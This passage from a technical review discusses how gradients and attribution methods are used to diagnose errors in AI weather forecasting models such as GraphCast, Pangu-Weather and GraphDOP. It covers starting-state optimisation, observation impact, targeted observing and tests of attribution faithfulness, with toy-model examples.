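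The corrected state is also ambiguous. A starting wind of 11.44 with the original moisture gives a forecast of 9, and so does a moisture of 4.98 with the original wind. The error may also not come from the starting state. Suppose the starting state was exactly right, but moisture in the real atmosphere adds 0.1625q² to the wind over two steps, where the model adds 0.105q². The real wind is then 6.4 + 2.6 = 9. The whole error comes from the model, but the procedure still changes the starting state until the forecast fits.

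### The 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6°C. Vonich and Hakim searched for a starting state from which GraphCast would have forecast the heatwave ten days ahead. When started from the ERA5 state for 20 June, GraphCast forecast a trough of low pressure over the region, but a strong ridge of high pressure formed there instead.

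They optimised the starting state twice, once to reduce errors over the whole globe and once for the Pacific Northwest alone. The error in the ten-day forecast for the region fell by about 85% with the global version and by over 90% with the regional one, which reproduced the ridge and the heat almost perfectly. The changes to the starting state were small. In the global version, no temperature changed by more than 1 kelvin and no horizontal wind by more than 1 metre per second. These changes are similar in size to the usual errors in an analysis.

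These corrections might improve only GraphCast's forecasts, so Vonich and Hakim gave the regional version to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, a finer grid and 24-hour steps. Its ten-day forecast from ERA5 had failed in much the same way as GraphCast's. From the corrected state, it forecast both the ridge and the heat, though it was 3–5°C too cool in parts of Washington and Oregon. The forecast hardly changed when they removed all details smaller than about three degrees across from the corrections. The improvement therefore came from broad patterns, which today's observing network may be able to measure. They concluded that the corrections mainly reflected errors in ERA5.

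During the first day, however, forecasts from the globally corrected state were further from ERA5 than the original forecast was. This fits their conclusion if ERA5 was wrong at the start, but it would also happen if the correction had moved an accurate starting state away from the truth to offset an error the model makes later.

### Forecasts beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. They began with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 14 days, because the gradient becomes harder to follow at long range. The ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case.

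For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and optimised forecasts of up to 32 days. The forecasts had statistically detectable skill for 33 days and met the usual threshold for practical usefulness for 27.5 days. Meteorologists have long put the limit for a single forecast at about two weeks, reasoning that small errors grow quickly and spread to larger scales.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the procedure used the following month's weather to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem. They define the limit as the lead time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error, whereas traditional studies measure how fast two nearly identical states diverge. By the traditional measure, GraphCast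 is chaotic too, with small differences doubling about once a day.

The corrections transferred much less well than in the heatwave case. Pangu-Weather improved most at four days, when they cut its average error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of its forecasts got worse. Vonich and Hakim suggest the transfer was weaker because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of GraphCast's two starting states, has no input for vertical wind and needs the data interpolated to its finer grid. But these differences also applied in the heatwave test, so that case was probably unusually favourable.

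### Better starting states, or compensation for the model's faults?

The average of the 732 corrections is some evidence that they repair real errors. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other researchers, including some who used weather-balloon data, had found that ERA5 makes parts of this circulation too weak. However, adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each case, which can't be checked against a known bias.

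Vonich and Hakim also doubt that the procedure resembles an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a neural network misclassify it. They reason that a corrected state has to produce a long sequence of accurate weather maps, not just one wrong label. The adjustable values in the starting state amount to only about 1.6% of the values in the 32-day sequence.

A match with the target is weak evidence that the starting state is right. Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, used almost the same method as Vonich and Hakim to simulate a more intense version of the 2021 heatwave. They adjusted the starting state of NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, to raise the temperature as far as possible, with a penalty for large changes. The simulated heatwave was up to 3.7°C more intense than the most extreme of 75 ordinary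 forecasts. It never happened, so gradient steps can lead a model to an unreal outcome as well as a real one. The comparison isn't exact, because Whittaker and Di Luca allowed temperature changes of up to 5 kelvins, whereas Vonich and Hakim's heatwave corrections stayed below 1 kelvin. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend testing such states in a conventional physical model.

In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used gradients from the AI model FuXi to find the small change in the starting state that would most alter the five-day forecast for each of 12 tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific. They then made the same changes in WRF, a regional physical model. In both models, these changes grew faster than random changes of the same size, and for Typhoon Chanthu the change moved the storm by more than 1,400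 kilometres. Gradients from an AI model can therefore find changes that matter in a physical model too. But these changes were chosen to alter a forecast as much as possible, so the experiment doesn't show that corrections fitted to past weather are right.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim kept the ERA5 starting state fixed for 36 dates in 2017 and adjusted GraphCast instead. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a compact correction to a network's existing parameters. A correction with 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% of the model's parameters, lowered the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state had. One could therefore attribute the same forecast error entirely to the starting state or entirely to the model. Adjusting both at once gave similar results whichever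 of the two they favoured.

They then used Pangu-Weather as a referee. The procedure accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it improved only GraphCast's, the procedure adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead. The table gives the average reduction in the error of 500-hectopascal height over ten days:

| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
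| Starting state, without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state with the referee, plus adjusted GraphCast parameters | 75% | does not apply |

The referee narrowed the gap between the two models from 64% (65% using the rounded figures in the table) to 10%. It also made the corrected states more useful to Pangu-Weather, as one would expect if a good part of the original corrections had compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

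However, the 31% is not the share of forecast error that came from the starting state. Both models learned from ERA5 and may share faults that comparing them would not reveal. The parameter adjustments aren't a clean measure of GraphCast's faults either. Without the matching change to the starting state, they improved the forecast for day one by 7% but made the forecast for day five 9% worse.

In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted separate parameter adjustments for each day of the forecast, which lowered the average error by 87%. With so much freedom, the procedure may just fit one particular sequence of weather. They write that this casts doubt on their earlier view that the 30-day forecasts were evidence of a longer limit to predictability, although those forecasts didn't use these adjustments.

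This ambiguity predates AI models. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error* cites a 2005 study by Isaksen and colleagues that corrected starting states with the adjoint of a physical model. Different measures of error led to very different corrections with similar benefits, and the corrections often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse. An optimised state shows that a different start would have given that model a better forecast. Researchers would need to compare that state with independent observations to find out whether the original analysis was wrong where the optimisation changed it.

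### Tracing errors to a region

Another way to find the source of an error is to give the model correct values in one region throughout the forecast and see whether other regions improve. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok combined this technique, called nudging or relaxation, with error gradients in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*. Their own model, ConvCastNet, has a coarse three-degree grid and 12-hour steps. After each step, they replaced the model's value Xᶠ with a blend of that value and the ERA5 value Xᵗ:

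X = ΛXᶠ + (1 − Λ)Xᵗ

The weight Λ is 1 where the model runs freely and 0 where ERA5 replaces it completely, with a gradual transition in between.

Nudging the model toward correct values in the tropics made little difference to forecasts for the middle latitudes. Even after eight days, the benefit reached only 10 to 15 degrees beyond the nudged region. But nudging near the ground or in the stratosphere significantly improved mid-latitude forecasts. Nudging removes both errors in the starting state and errors the model makes later, so it cannot separate the two.

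Correct values did not always improve forecasts. Nudging the air near the ground toward them made forecasts of geopotential worse in the stratosphere and in parts of the tropical upper air, possibly because errors at different heights had partly cancelled each other before.

Perkan and colleagues also computed error gradients for Hurricane Ian, from a forecast that started on 23 September 2022. They used the absolute error, so each output's weight depends on whether the forecast was too high or too low, not on the size of the error. Up to eight days ahead, the error around the storm was mainly sensitive to winds over the Caribbean. At ten and twelve days, the sensitive area also included parts of the Pacific, Asia and Europe. The gradients' signs suggest that stronger westerly winds south of the Caribbean islands and weaker ones to the north would have reduced the error, which amounts to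 moving the jet stream slightly south.

The two methods don't fully agree about the tropics. Averaged over 2020 to 2022, the eight-day error between about 40 and 50 degrees north was noticeably sensitive to humidity near the equator, yet nudging the tropics had hardly improved forecasts at those latitudes. Perkan and colleagues suggest that stronger influences from the middle and high latitudes outweigh those from the tropics. The averaging may also contribute to the disagreement, because they averaged magnitudes, so influences of opposite sign add up in the average even though they can cancel in a real forecast.

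### Measuring the value of an observation

Weather centres also need to know which observations are worth having. The most direct test is a data-denial experiment, which withholds one kind of observation and measures how much worse the results become. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) found that withholding data from any of the satellite instruments generally increased the errors of an AI system that estimates the state of the atmosphere. With a physical model, each test requires rerunning the whole assimilation and forecast system, often for weeks of weather. The test takes less computation with an AI system that starts from observations. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), it only requires feeding in the remaining observations and rerunning the forecasts.

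Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI) instead estimates the effect of every observation in a single calculation. It compares forecasts from two states. The background x_b is a short earlier forecast, made before the new observations arrived, and the analysis x_a includes them. The forecast error from a starting state x is

e(x) = (M(x) − x_ref)ᵀ C (M(x) − x_ref)

where M(x) is the forecast, x_ref is the state that later occurred and C sets the weight of each variable and place. The change in error due to the observations is approximately

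e(x_a) − e(x_b) ≈ (x_a − x_b)ᵀ [M_bᵀ C (M(x_b) − x_ref) + M_aᵀ C (M(x_a) − x_ref)]

M_bᵀ and M_aᵀ are the adjoints of the forecasts from the background and the analysis. Each adjoint propagates its forecast's error back to the initial time, and the result is multiplied by the change the observations made to the initial state. In a conventional system, a further step links that change to the individual observations. A negative score means an observation reduced the error.

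FSOI is a contribution method that uses the background as its baseline. It averages the error's gradients at the two ends of the line between background and analysis, whereas Integrated Gradients averages them along the whole line.

In the toy model, suppose that the background was a wind of 8 and a moisture of 5, and that two measurements changed these to 10 and 4. The wind two steps later was again 9. The forecast from the background is 7.745, with an error of −1.255, and the forecast from the analysis is 8.08, with an error of −0.92. The scores are:

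wind measurement: 2 × [0.64 × (−1.255) + 0.64 × (−0.92)] = −2.78

moisture measurement: −1 × [1.05 × (−1.255) + 0.84 × (−0.92)] = +2.09

The total is −0.69, close to the actual change in squared error of −0.73. The moisture measurement may have been perfectly accurate, even though it appears harmful. If the model underestimates the effect of moisture, as in the earlier example, its forecasts are too weak, and any measurement that weakens them further gets a bad score.

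FSOI and data denial can also disagree because FSOI estimates an observation's impact while all the others are present, whereas in a denial experiment other instruments may make up for the missing one. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2026) proposes an even quicker estimate that uses an ensemble instead of an adjoint, but recommends it only as a first step before fuller evaluations.

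*Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Observation Impact Analysis in Atmospheric State Estimation* (Jeon, Kang and colleagues, 2024) ranked 11 types of observation by their effect on a neural network's estimate of the atmosphere over East Asia. Three attribution methods gave similar rankings. The scores show which observations the network used most, but not whether those observations improved a later forecast.

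### GraphDOP's ranking of observations

The calculation is simpler for GraphDOP, ECMWF's prototype that forecasts directly from observations. Laloyaux and colleagues used the observations from the current 12-hour window as x_a and the model's own forecast of those observations as x_b. The difference has one entry per observation, so each entry's term in the formula is that observation's score. They used a reduced version of GraphDOP, trained on a selection of instruments, and averaged the scores over the first two months of 2023.

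Most types of observation reduced the 12-hour forecast error. Channels 1 and 22 of ATMS, a satellite microwave instrument, were among the most valuable. Channel 1 is sensitive to the surface and channel 22 to humidity. Channels 4 and 17 increased the error. Both pick up a mixture of signals from the surface and the air, which may be hard for the model to separate. The ranking depends partly on the definition of error, which counted every observation equally, so the most numerous types dominated the total.

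When Laloyaux and colleagues looked separately at temperature, wind or geopotential at a given height, the most useful observations 12 hours ahead were usually weather-balloon measurements of the same quantity at the same height. At 36 hours, the microwave channels mattered more.

A test in Antarctica showed a similar shift. The target was the error in temperature at 850 hectopascals, measured at balloon stations around the coast. In one-day forecasts, balloon measurements of that temperature accounted for about 3% of the total impact, against 2% for one infrared satellite channel. In four-day forecasts, the balloons' share fell to about 0.5% and the satellite channel's rose to 3%. A few coastal stations provide little information about weather that is still far away, whereas satellites cover the whole region.

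Surface-pressure measurements had more impact in remote places, such as the oceans, than in Europe or the United States, where there are many of them. For ATMS channel 22, the most valuable measurements came near the end of the 12-hour window, probably because they were the most recent.

Some scores reflected GraphDOP's bias, as in the toy example. The model is a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada. Temperature measurements there tended to score as harmful if they were colder than its forecast and helpful if they were warmer. A weather centre that discarded every observation with a bad score could therefore lose accurate data. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest withholding the types of observation that consistently score badly to see whether forecasts improve, but they have not yet done so.

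### Storm Pedro and targeted observing

Research aircraft can drop instruments into areas that satellites and balloons observe poorly, and error gradients might show where such measurements would help most. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) examined this possibility for Storm Pedro, which brought flooding to France and gusts of 36 metres per second to Spain between 17 and 20 February 2026. Three field campaigns made more than 20 research flights between 13 and 19 February.

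Doyle and Lloveras started a five-day GraphCast forecast on 13 February. Near western Europe, its 500-hectopascal height was about 80 metres too high in one place and 100 metres too low in another. They computed the gradient of the error over western Europe and the eastern Atlantic, and then optimised the starting state as Vonich and Hakim had done. The error was sensitive to sea-level pressure along the Gulf Stream, thousands of kilometres upstream. The largest changes to the starting state were near a ridge of high pressure. These changes grew quickly as they travelled along the jet stream, and removed much of the error near Europe.

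Doyle and Lloveras also tested the western and eastern parts of the correction separately. The western part grew faster and altered the jet stream, the bands of moist air over the Atlantic and the trough that affected Europe. The eastern part grew more slowly and mainly changed the flow north of the jet. This suggests that better data from the western area might have helped more, if the correction represents a real error in the analysis. An experiment that withheld the aircraft data from those areas could test this.

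These maps could not have guided the flights, because Doyle and Lloveras calculated the error from ERA5 data for 18 February. To plan a flight, forecasters need a target that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the amount of rain in the forecast. They could also use the method of Pu and colleagues, which searches for the change that would most alter the forecast. For Typhoon Chanthu, the most important area for a one-day forecast was close to the storm's centre. For a five-day forecast, it stretched from the western Pacific to western China, which is too large for a few aircraft to cover.

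Sending an aircraft to observe a sensitive area is worthwhile only if the analysis there is likely to be wrong, because extra measurements add little where existing ones already determine the state well. Even well-placed observations have mixed results. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026) cites a review by Majumdar which found that targeted observations can improve forecasts, but the benefit depends strongly on the measure of error, the type of observation, the forecast model, the assimilation system and the choice of cases.

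## Whether an attribution is true to the model

An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Physical fidelity is how well the model's own sensitivities match those of the atmosphere. If a model has poor physical fidelity, a faithful attribution map will look wrong. For example, if Rasp and Thuerey's network really used the weather near Hawaii to forecast London's temperature three days later, a faithful map has to show Hawaii. A method that faded out distant influences would produce a more plausible map but hide the model's fault.

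### Why a sensible-looking map is weak evidence

Researchers have mostly judged attribution maps by whether they make physical sense. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argue in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that an explanation can make sense to a scientist without describing the strategy the model uses, and that an explanation that seems strange can be correct. The judgement also depends on what the scientist already believes about the problem.

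Some attribution maps look coherent for reasons unrelated to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) mentions edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without using the neural network. On a weather map, an edge detector would pick out fronts, where a meteorologist expects to find influence. Input×Gradient has a similar weakness. It multiplies each gradient by the input, so an unusually deep low can get large scores even if the gradients there are mostly noise.

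Plausibility is also a poor way to choose between methods that disagree. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise the decade from a map of one year's temperatures in climate simulations. For the simulated year 2068, Deep SHAP and the basic LRP rule gave scores of opposite sign in some regions, although both used a baseline of zero. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of people who use such methods in many fields, in which 84% of those interviewed had met disagreements of this kind in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online part of the study, people either settled the matter by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

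### Comparing the gradient with actual changes

The most direct test of a gradient, called the finite-difference test, is to change an input slightly, rerun the forecast and compare the change in the forecast with the change the gradient predicts. In the toy model, raising the moisture q from 4 to 4.1 changes the two-step wind by 0.08505. The gradient predicts 0.084, which is 1.2% too low. With a change of 0.01 in q, the prediction is only 0.12% too low.

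With a correct gradient, the percentage error shrinks along with the change. Suppose a programming error made the backward pass ignore the moisture that survives into the second step. The pass would return a sensitivity of 0.64 instead of 0.84, and the error would stay near 24% however small the change. Very small changes cause a different problem, because computers round numbers. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found that the output of some networks did not change at all when they made the steps too small.

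GraphCast has too many inputs to test one by one, but an analyst can change many at once in a random pattern and compare the total response with the sum of the predicted effects. A few such patterns would expose most errors. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) tested an early neural weather model with the pattern that its Jacobian amplified most. For small changes, the predicted response followed the actual one reasonably closely. The comparison used area averages, which could hide local errors that cancel.

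*MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), on the adjoint of a physical ocean and atmosphere model, gives three reasons the test can fail: the change may be too large for a linear estimate, the developers may have deliberately simplified a difficult process in the adjoint, or the adjoint code may contain an error. Comparing the adjoint with the tangent-linear model reveals errors in the adjoint code. AI weather models rarely need the deliberate simplifications, so a discrepancy that persists when the change is small usually comes from a programming or rounding error.

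Passing this test shows that the gradient describes how the model responds to small changes, at that state and in the directions tested, but not whether the atmosphere would respond the same way. Dobra and colleagues make this point about their own gradients, which agreed with their model's output but were ten to a hundred times larger in the Pacific than those from physical models.

### Checking the sum

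Passing the completeness check means that the contributions add up to the difference between the two forecasts, which does not show that the method assigned them to the right inputs. In the toy model with a zero baseline, the correct contributions are 6.4 for wind and 1.68 for moisture, but swapping the two values would also pass the check because their sum stays the same.

### Randomising the weights

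Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, all at once, one layer at a time or cumulatively from layer to layer, and computed the attribution map again. If the new map looks like the original, the original can't have depended much on what the network learned.

A related test uses a network trained on scrambled data. For a weather model, the developers would train a second network on initial states paired with the outcomes of other, randomly chosen days, and compare the two networks' attribution maps.

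Some popular methods fail the randomisation test. One is guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found its maps to be independent of both the weights and the training data. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method tested that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

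The result depends on the task as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation then passed, as did the plain gradient. A method may therefore fail partly because the test images contain one object that any network, trained or not, would respond to.

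Passing this test is weak evidence that an attribution map is correct. A gradient map with every sign reversed would be wrong everywhere, yet it would change just as much as the correct map when the weights changed.

### Removing the high-ranked inputs

Perturbation tests check an attribution's ranking of the inputs. The analyst replaces the highest-scoring inputs with neutral values, a few per cent at a time, and records how quickly the output changes. If the ranking is good, the output should change faster than when the analyst starts with low-scoring or randomly chosen inputs. In another version, the analyst replaces random groups of inputs and measures how well the sum of each group's scores predicts the change in the output.

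In the toy model, setting the wind to zero lowers the forecast by 6.4, and setting the moisture to zero lowers it by 1.68. The contributions rank the inputs in the same order. The sensitivities, 0.64 for wind and 0.84 for moisture, are exactly right but rank moisture first, so they fail this test. Replacing an input with a neutral value measures its contribution, so the test can't fairly judge a sensitivity. Researchers often call the result a "faithfulness" score, but it measures faithfulness only for methods meant to estimate contributions.

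Even for contributions, a good result shows only that a method did better than the others tested. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, note that the winning method's ranking may still be far from the best possible one, because nobody knows how fast the output could have changed. The altered states are also often unrealistic, which can itself change the forecast.

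### Benchmarks with known answers

To avoid these problems, Mamalakis and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew the true contributions. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature anomalies on a coarse grid with 458 ocean cells, keeping the correlations between cells the same as in observations. As in the experiment with 360 networks, the target was a sum of separate functions, one of each cell's anomaly. Each function was made of straight segments with different slopes and was zero when the anomaly was zero, so its value was the cell's true contribution for a zero baseline.

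A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the rest. On 100,000 test maps, the average correlation between the attribution scores and the true contributions was about 0.8 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, the basic LRP rule and occlusion of single cells. It was close to zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

The gradient's poor result is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because the gradient measures a cell's sensitivity and is being compared with the cell's contribution. If a cell's function has a slope of 2, its sensitivity is 2, but its contribution is 2 when the anomaly is +1 and −2 when the anomaly is −1. Since warm and cold anomalies are equally common, the agreement and disagreement cancel on average.

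The alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP wrongly gave every cell the same sign as the prediction, so in one example the Atlantic appeared to raise a value that it had lowered. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied the rule to a linear model, it marked only the cells with positive contributions, as intended. The sign errors therefore seem to arise with more complex models.

An attribution can also be faithful to a model that is itself wrong, as happened with the linear model. That model explained only 65% of the variation, and its Input×Gradient scores had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the true attributions. Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, so the mismatch came entirely from what the model had learned.

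The two sources of error are harder to separate for the neural network, because a network that predicts almost perfectly may still have learned a different formula from the true one. The true formula also has no interactions between inputs, so the benchmark doesn't test how well the methods work when, for example, the effect of moisture depends on the wind.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* extended the idea to convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The network judged whether circles or squares covered more of a picture, with over 99% accuracy. Relative to a blank picture, pixels in the circles should count towards one answer and pixels in the squares towards the other. In the examples shown, scores from Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP correlated with this ground truth at only 0.5 to 0.6. A composite form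 of LRP, which uses different rules in different layers, reached 0.8 to 0.9, while the alpha-1-beta-0 rule reached only 0.1 to 0.2.

Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same. Converting temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius shifts the inputs in a similar way. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most LRP rules now assigned no attribution to the interior of the shapes and highlighted their outlines. The shapes' pixels had become zero, so a zero baseline now represented a completely filled picture instead of a blank one. The gradient and Deep SHAP maps changed little.

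In their last test, Mamalakis and colleagues used a network almost twice as deep to count atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in climate simulations. Maps from the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule were too noisy for them to draw firm conclusions. This task had no known correct attribution, and the network was right only 62% of the time, so poor training may have added to the noise. Still, methods that did well on a simple network did worse on more complex ones, and a ten-day GraphCast forecast passes through a far larger network 40 times.

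### Scoring methods on five criteria

Bommer and colleagues compared methods without a known answer. They used the networks that recognise decades, one fully connected and one convolutional, and scored each method on five criteria with two measures for each. A score of 0 means no better than a random map, and 1 is perfect. The fully connected network gave these results:

| Criterion | What it measures | Result |
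|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How little the map changes when the input changes slightly | All methods similar, at 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Whether replacing high-scoring inputs changes the answer | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP best, at up to 0.6; sensitivity methods lower, some below 0 |
| Randomisation | How much the map changes with altered weights, or when explaining a different decade | Sensitivity methods best with altered weights; all methods weaker for different decades |
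| Complexity | Whether a few inputs have most of the total score | Contribution methods somewhat better on one measure; all poor on the other |
| Localisation | Whether the highest scores fall in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic | All methods low |

Only faithfulness and randomisation directly test whether a map is true to the model. A concise map is easier to read, but a forecast may depend on a wide area. Localisation tests whether the map matches a physical expectation, and Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may mean they chose the wrong region. The sensitivity methods score low on faithfulness for the same reason as in the toy model, which is that the test measures contributions rather than sensitivity.

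In the convolutional network, the rankings for faithfulness and randomisation were similar, but the rankings for the other three criteria changed. Composite LRP, which came closest to the truth in the test with circles and squares, was less faithful here than the other leading contribution methods. Bommer and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide which properties matter for their task and test the methods on their own network. They also suggest using a sensitivity method alongside a contribution method.

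### A limit on what contributions can show

People often read a positive contribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the forecast, and a contribution of zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that neither conclusion follows. The reason is easiest to see in three versions of the toy model that differ only in how moisture affects the wind:

| Effect of moisture on the two-step wind | Contribution at q = 4, baseline 0 | Sensitivity at q = 4 |
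|---|---|---|
| 0.105q² | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Rises by 0.84 per unit up to q = 3, then falls at the same rate | 1.68 | −0.84 |
| Rises by 0.84 per unit up to q = 2, then stays level | 1.68 | 0 |

All three contributions are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from the number 1.68 whether a little more moisture would strengthen the wind, as in the first version, weaken it, as in the second, or make no difference, as in the third.

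The theorem generalises this example under three conditions. First, the attribution method must be complete, so that contributions add up, and linear, so that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would give. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. Second, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Third, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way within that range and almost any other way outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are.

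Suppose that a user wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Then, for any rule the user might apply,

true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

where each rate is the worst case over all models with that behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always giving the same answer gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

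This is a statement about worst cases. Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. They proved that for one family of very simple models with a single input, the sign of the contribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. None of these networks forecast the weather, so the error rate for an AI weather model could be different.

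Despite the theorem, contributions still measure what they are defined to measure. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to a baseline that lies within the range of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on the changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to changes in any of ten inputs. A ten-day GraphCast forecast takes up to a minute on one chip, so 20,000 would take up to two weeks. To test one particular change, a forecaster needs only one extra run.

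*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it puts every pair in order. The earlier models 2a and 2b show why. They make identical forecasts whenever a equals b, but a faithful ranking puts a first for 2a and b first for 2b. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave a and b tied.

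### When a robust map is a wrong map

The robustness criterion requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. One common measure is

R = max ‖A(x) − A(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

where A is the attribution map, δ is any small change to the input x, and a lower R is better. A method that returned the same map for every forecast would get a perfect score of zero.

In weather forecasting, a correct explanation can change when the input changes only slightly. Suppose that rain falls only when moisture exceeds 4, and then increases by 2 for each extra unit. The sensitivity is 0 at a moisture of 3.9 and 2 at 4.1. A method that smoothed over the threshold might report 1 in both cases, which would be robust but incorrect. Higgs and colleagues warn that near such thresholds a lack of robustness may reflect physical realism rather than a fault in the method. The same applies when two almost identical initial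 states lead to different storm tracks.

Noise in the network's gradients also makes maps change abruptly, and R doesn't separate this noise from a real threshold. A finite-difference test at each of the two states would show whether both maps are true to the model, but not whether the abrupt change is physically correct.

### How far an exact gradient settles the matter

Most of this testing is arguably unnecessary for sensitivity maps. The gradient is the derivative of the model's output, so if the software computed it correctly, it is by definition the model's local response. It requires no baseline and no theory of how to divide credit among the inputs, which makes sensitivities easier to justify than the results of any contribution method.

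But this defence covers only the raw gradient. SmoothGrad's averages, maps of absolute values and fitted ellipses are summaries that can each lose or distort information in the gradient. The definition also does not specify how small a change must be for the gradient to estimate its effect well. In a deep network with noisy gradients, the estimate may fail for changes much smaller than a typical analysis error, and the only way to find where it fails is to run the model again.

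A description of how a model responds to its inputs does not explain how the model produces that response. O'Loughlin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that many so-called explanations are "useful summary statistics" of a model's predictions. An exact gradient is such a statistic, but two networks with different internal calculations can have the same gradient.

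An exact gradient can also be physically implausible, as Tian and colleagues found for GraphCast in a study that Higgs and colleagues describe.

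## Whether AI weather models' sensitivities match those of physical models

Researchers can't measure the atmosphere's sensitivities directly, because they would have to observe the same day twice with only one condition changed, such as slightly higher humidity over the Azores. Instead, they judge how physically realistic an AI model's sensitivities are by comparing them with those from the adjoint of a physical model. Two such comparisons seem to contradict each other. In one, a neural network's sensitivities for a European storm closely resembled the adjoint's, but in the other, GraphCast's sensitivities had features that make no physical sense.

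### Why an adjoint is a reference and not the truth

An adjoint gives the sensitivities of its own physical model, which differs from the atmosphere. In an earlier example, moisture added 0.1625q² to the real wind over two steps, but only 0.105q² in the toy model. At q = 4, the wind's sensitivity to moisture is therefore 1.3 in reality and 0.84 in the toy model. An AI model that had learned the correct value would seem 55% too sensitive if it were compared with the toy model.

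Adjoints also leave out some of the physics. *Initial Condition Sensitivity and Predictability of a Severe Extratropical Cyclone* (2014), by James Doyle and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes an adjoint of the laboratory's regional weather model, COAMPS. The adjoint includes condensation, rain and deep convection, but it neglects ice and radiation, which are harder to linearise, and ignores how small changes would affect vertical mixing. Adjoint sensitivities also depend on the grid's resolution. Doyle and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Ancell and Mass in which sensitivities from finer grids predicted larger changes in the forecast.

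A mismatch between the sensitivities of a neural network and those of COAMPS, a physical model, doesn't show which model is wrong. A close match is more informative, because the two models calculate their forecasts in very different ways and are unlikely to share a spurious pattern by chance. They aren't fully independent, though, since the network learned from ERA5, which was produced partly with a physical model.

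### Cyclone Xynthia in two models

Storm Xynthia formed south of the Azores on 26 February 2010, passed over Portugal and northern Spain, and reached western France two days later, killing more than 50 people. Doyle and colleagues used the COAMPS adjoint to find what the storm's winds depended on. Baño-Medina and colleagues then did the same calculation with an AI model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), which represents global weather patterns as sums of waves. SFNO forecasts 73 variables in six-hour steps, on a quarter-degree grid with 13 pressure levels.

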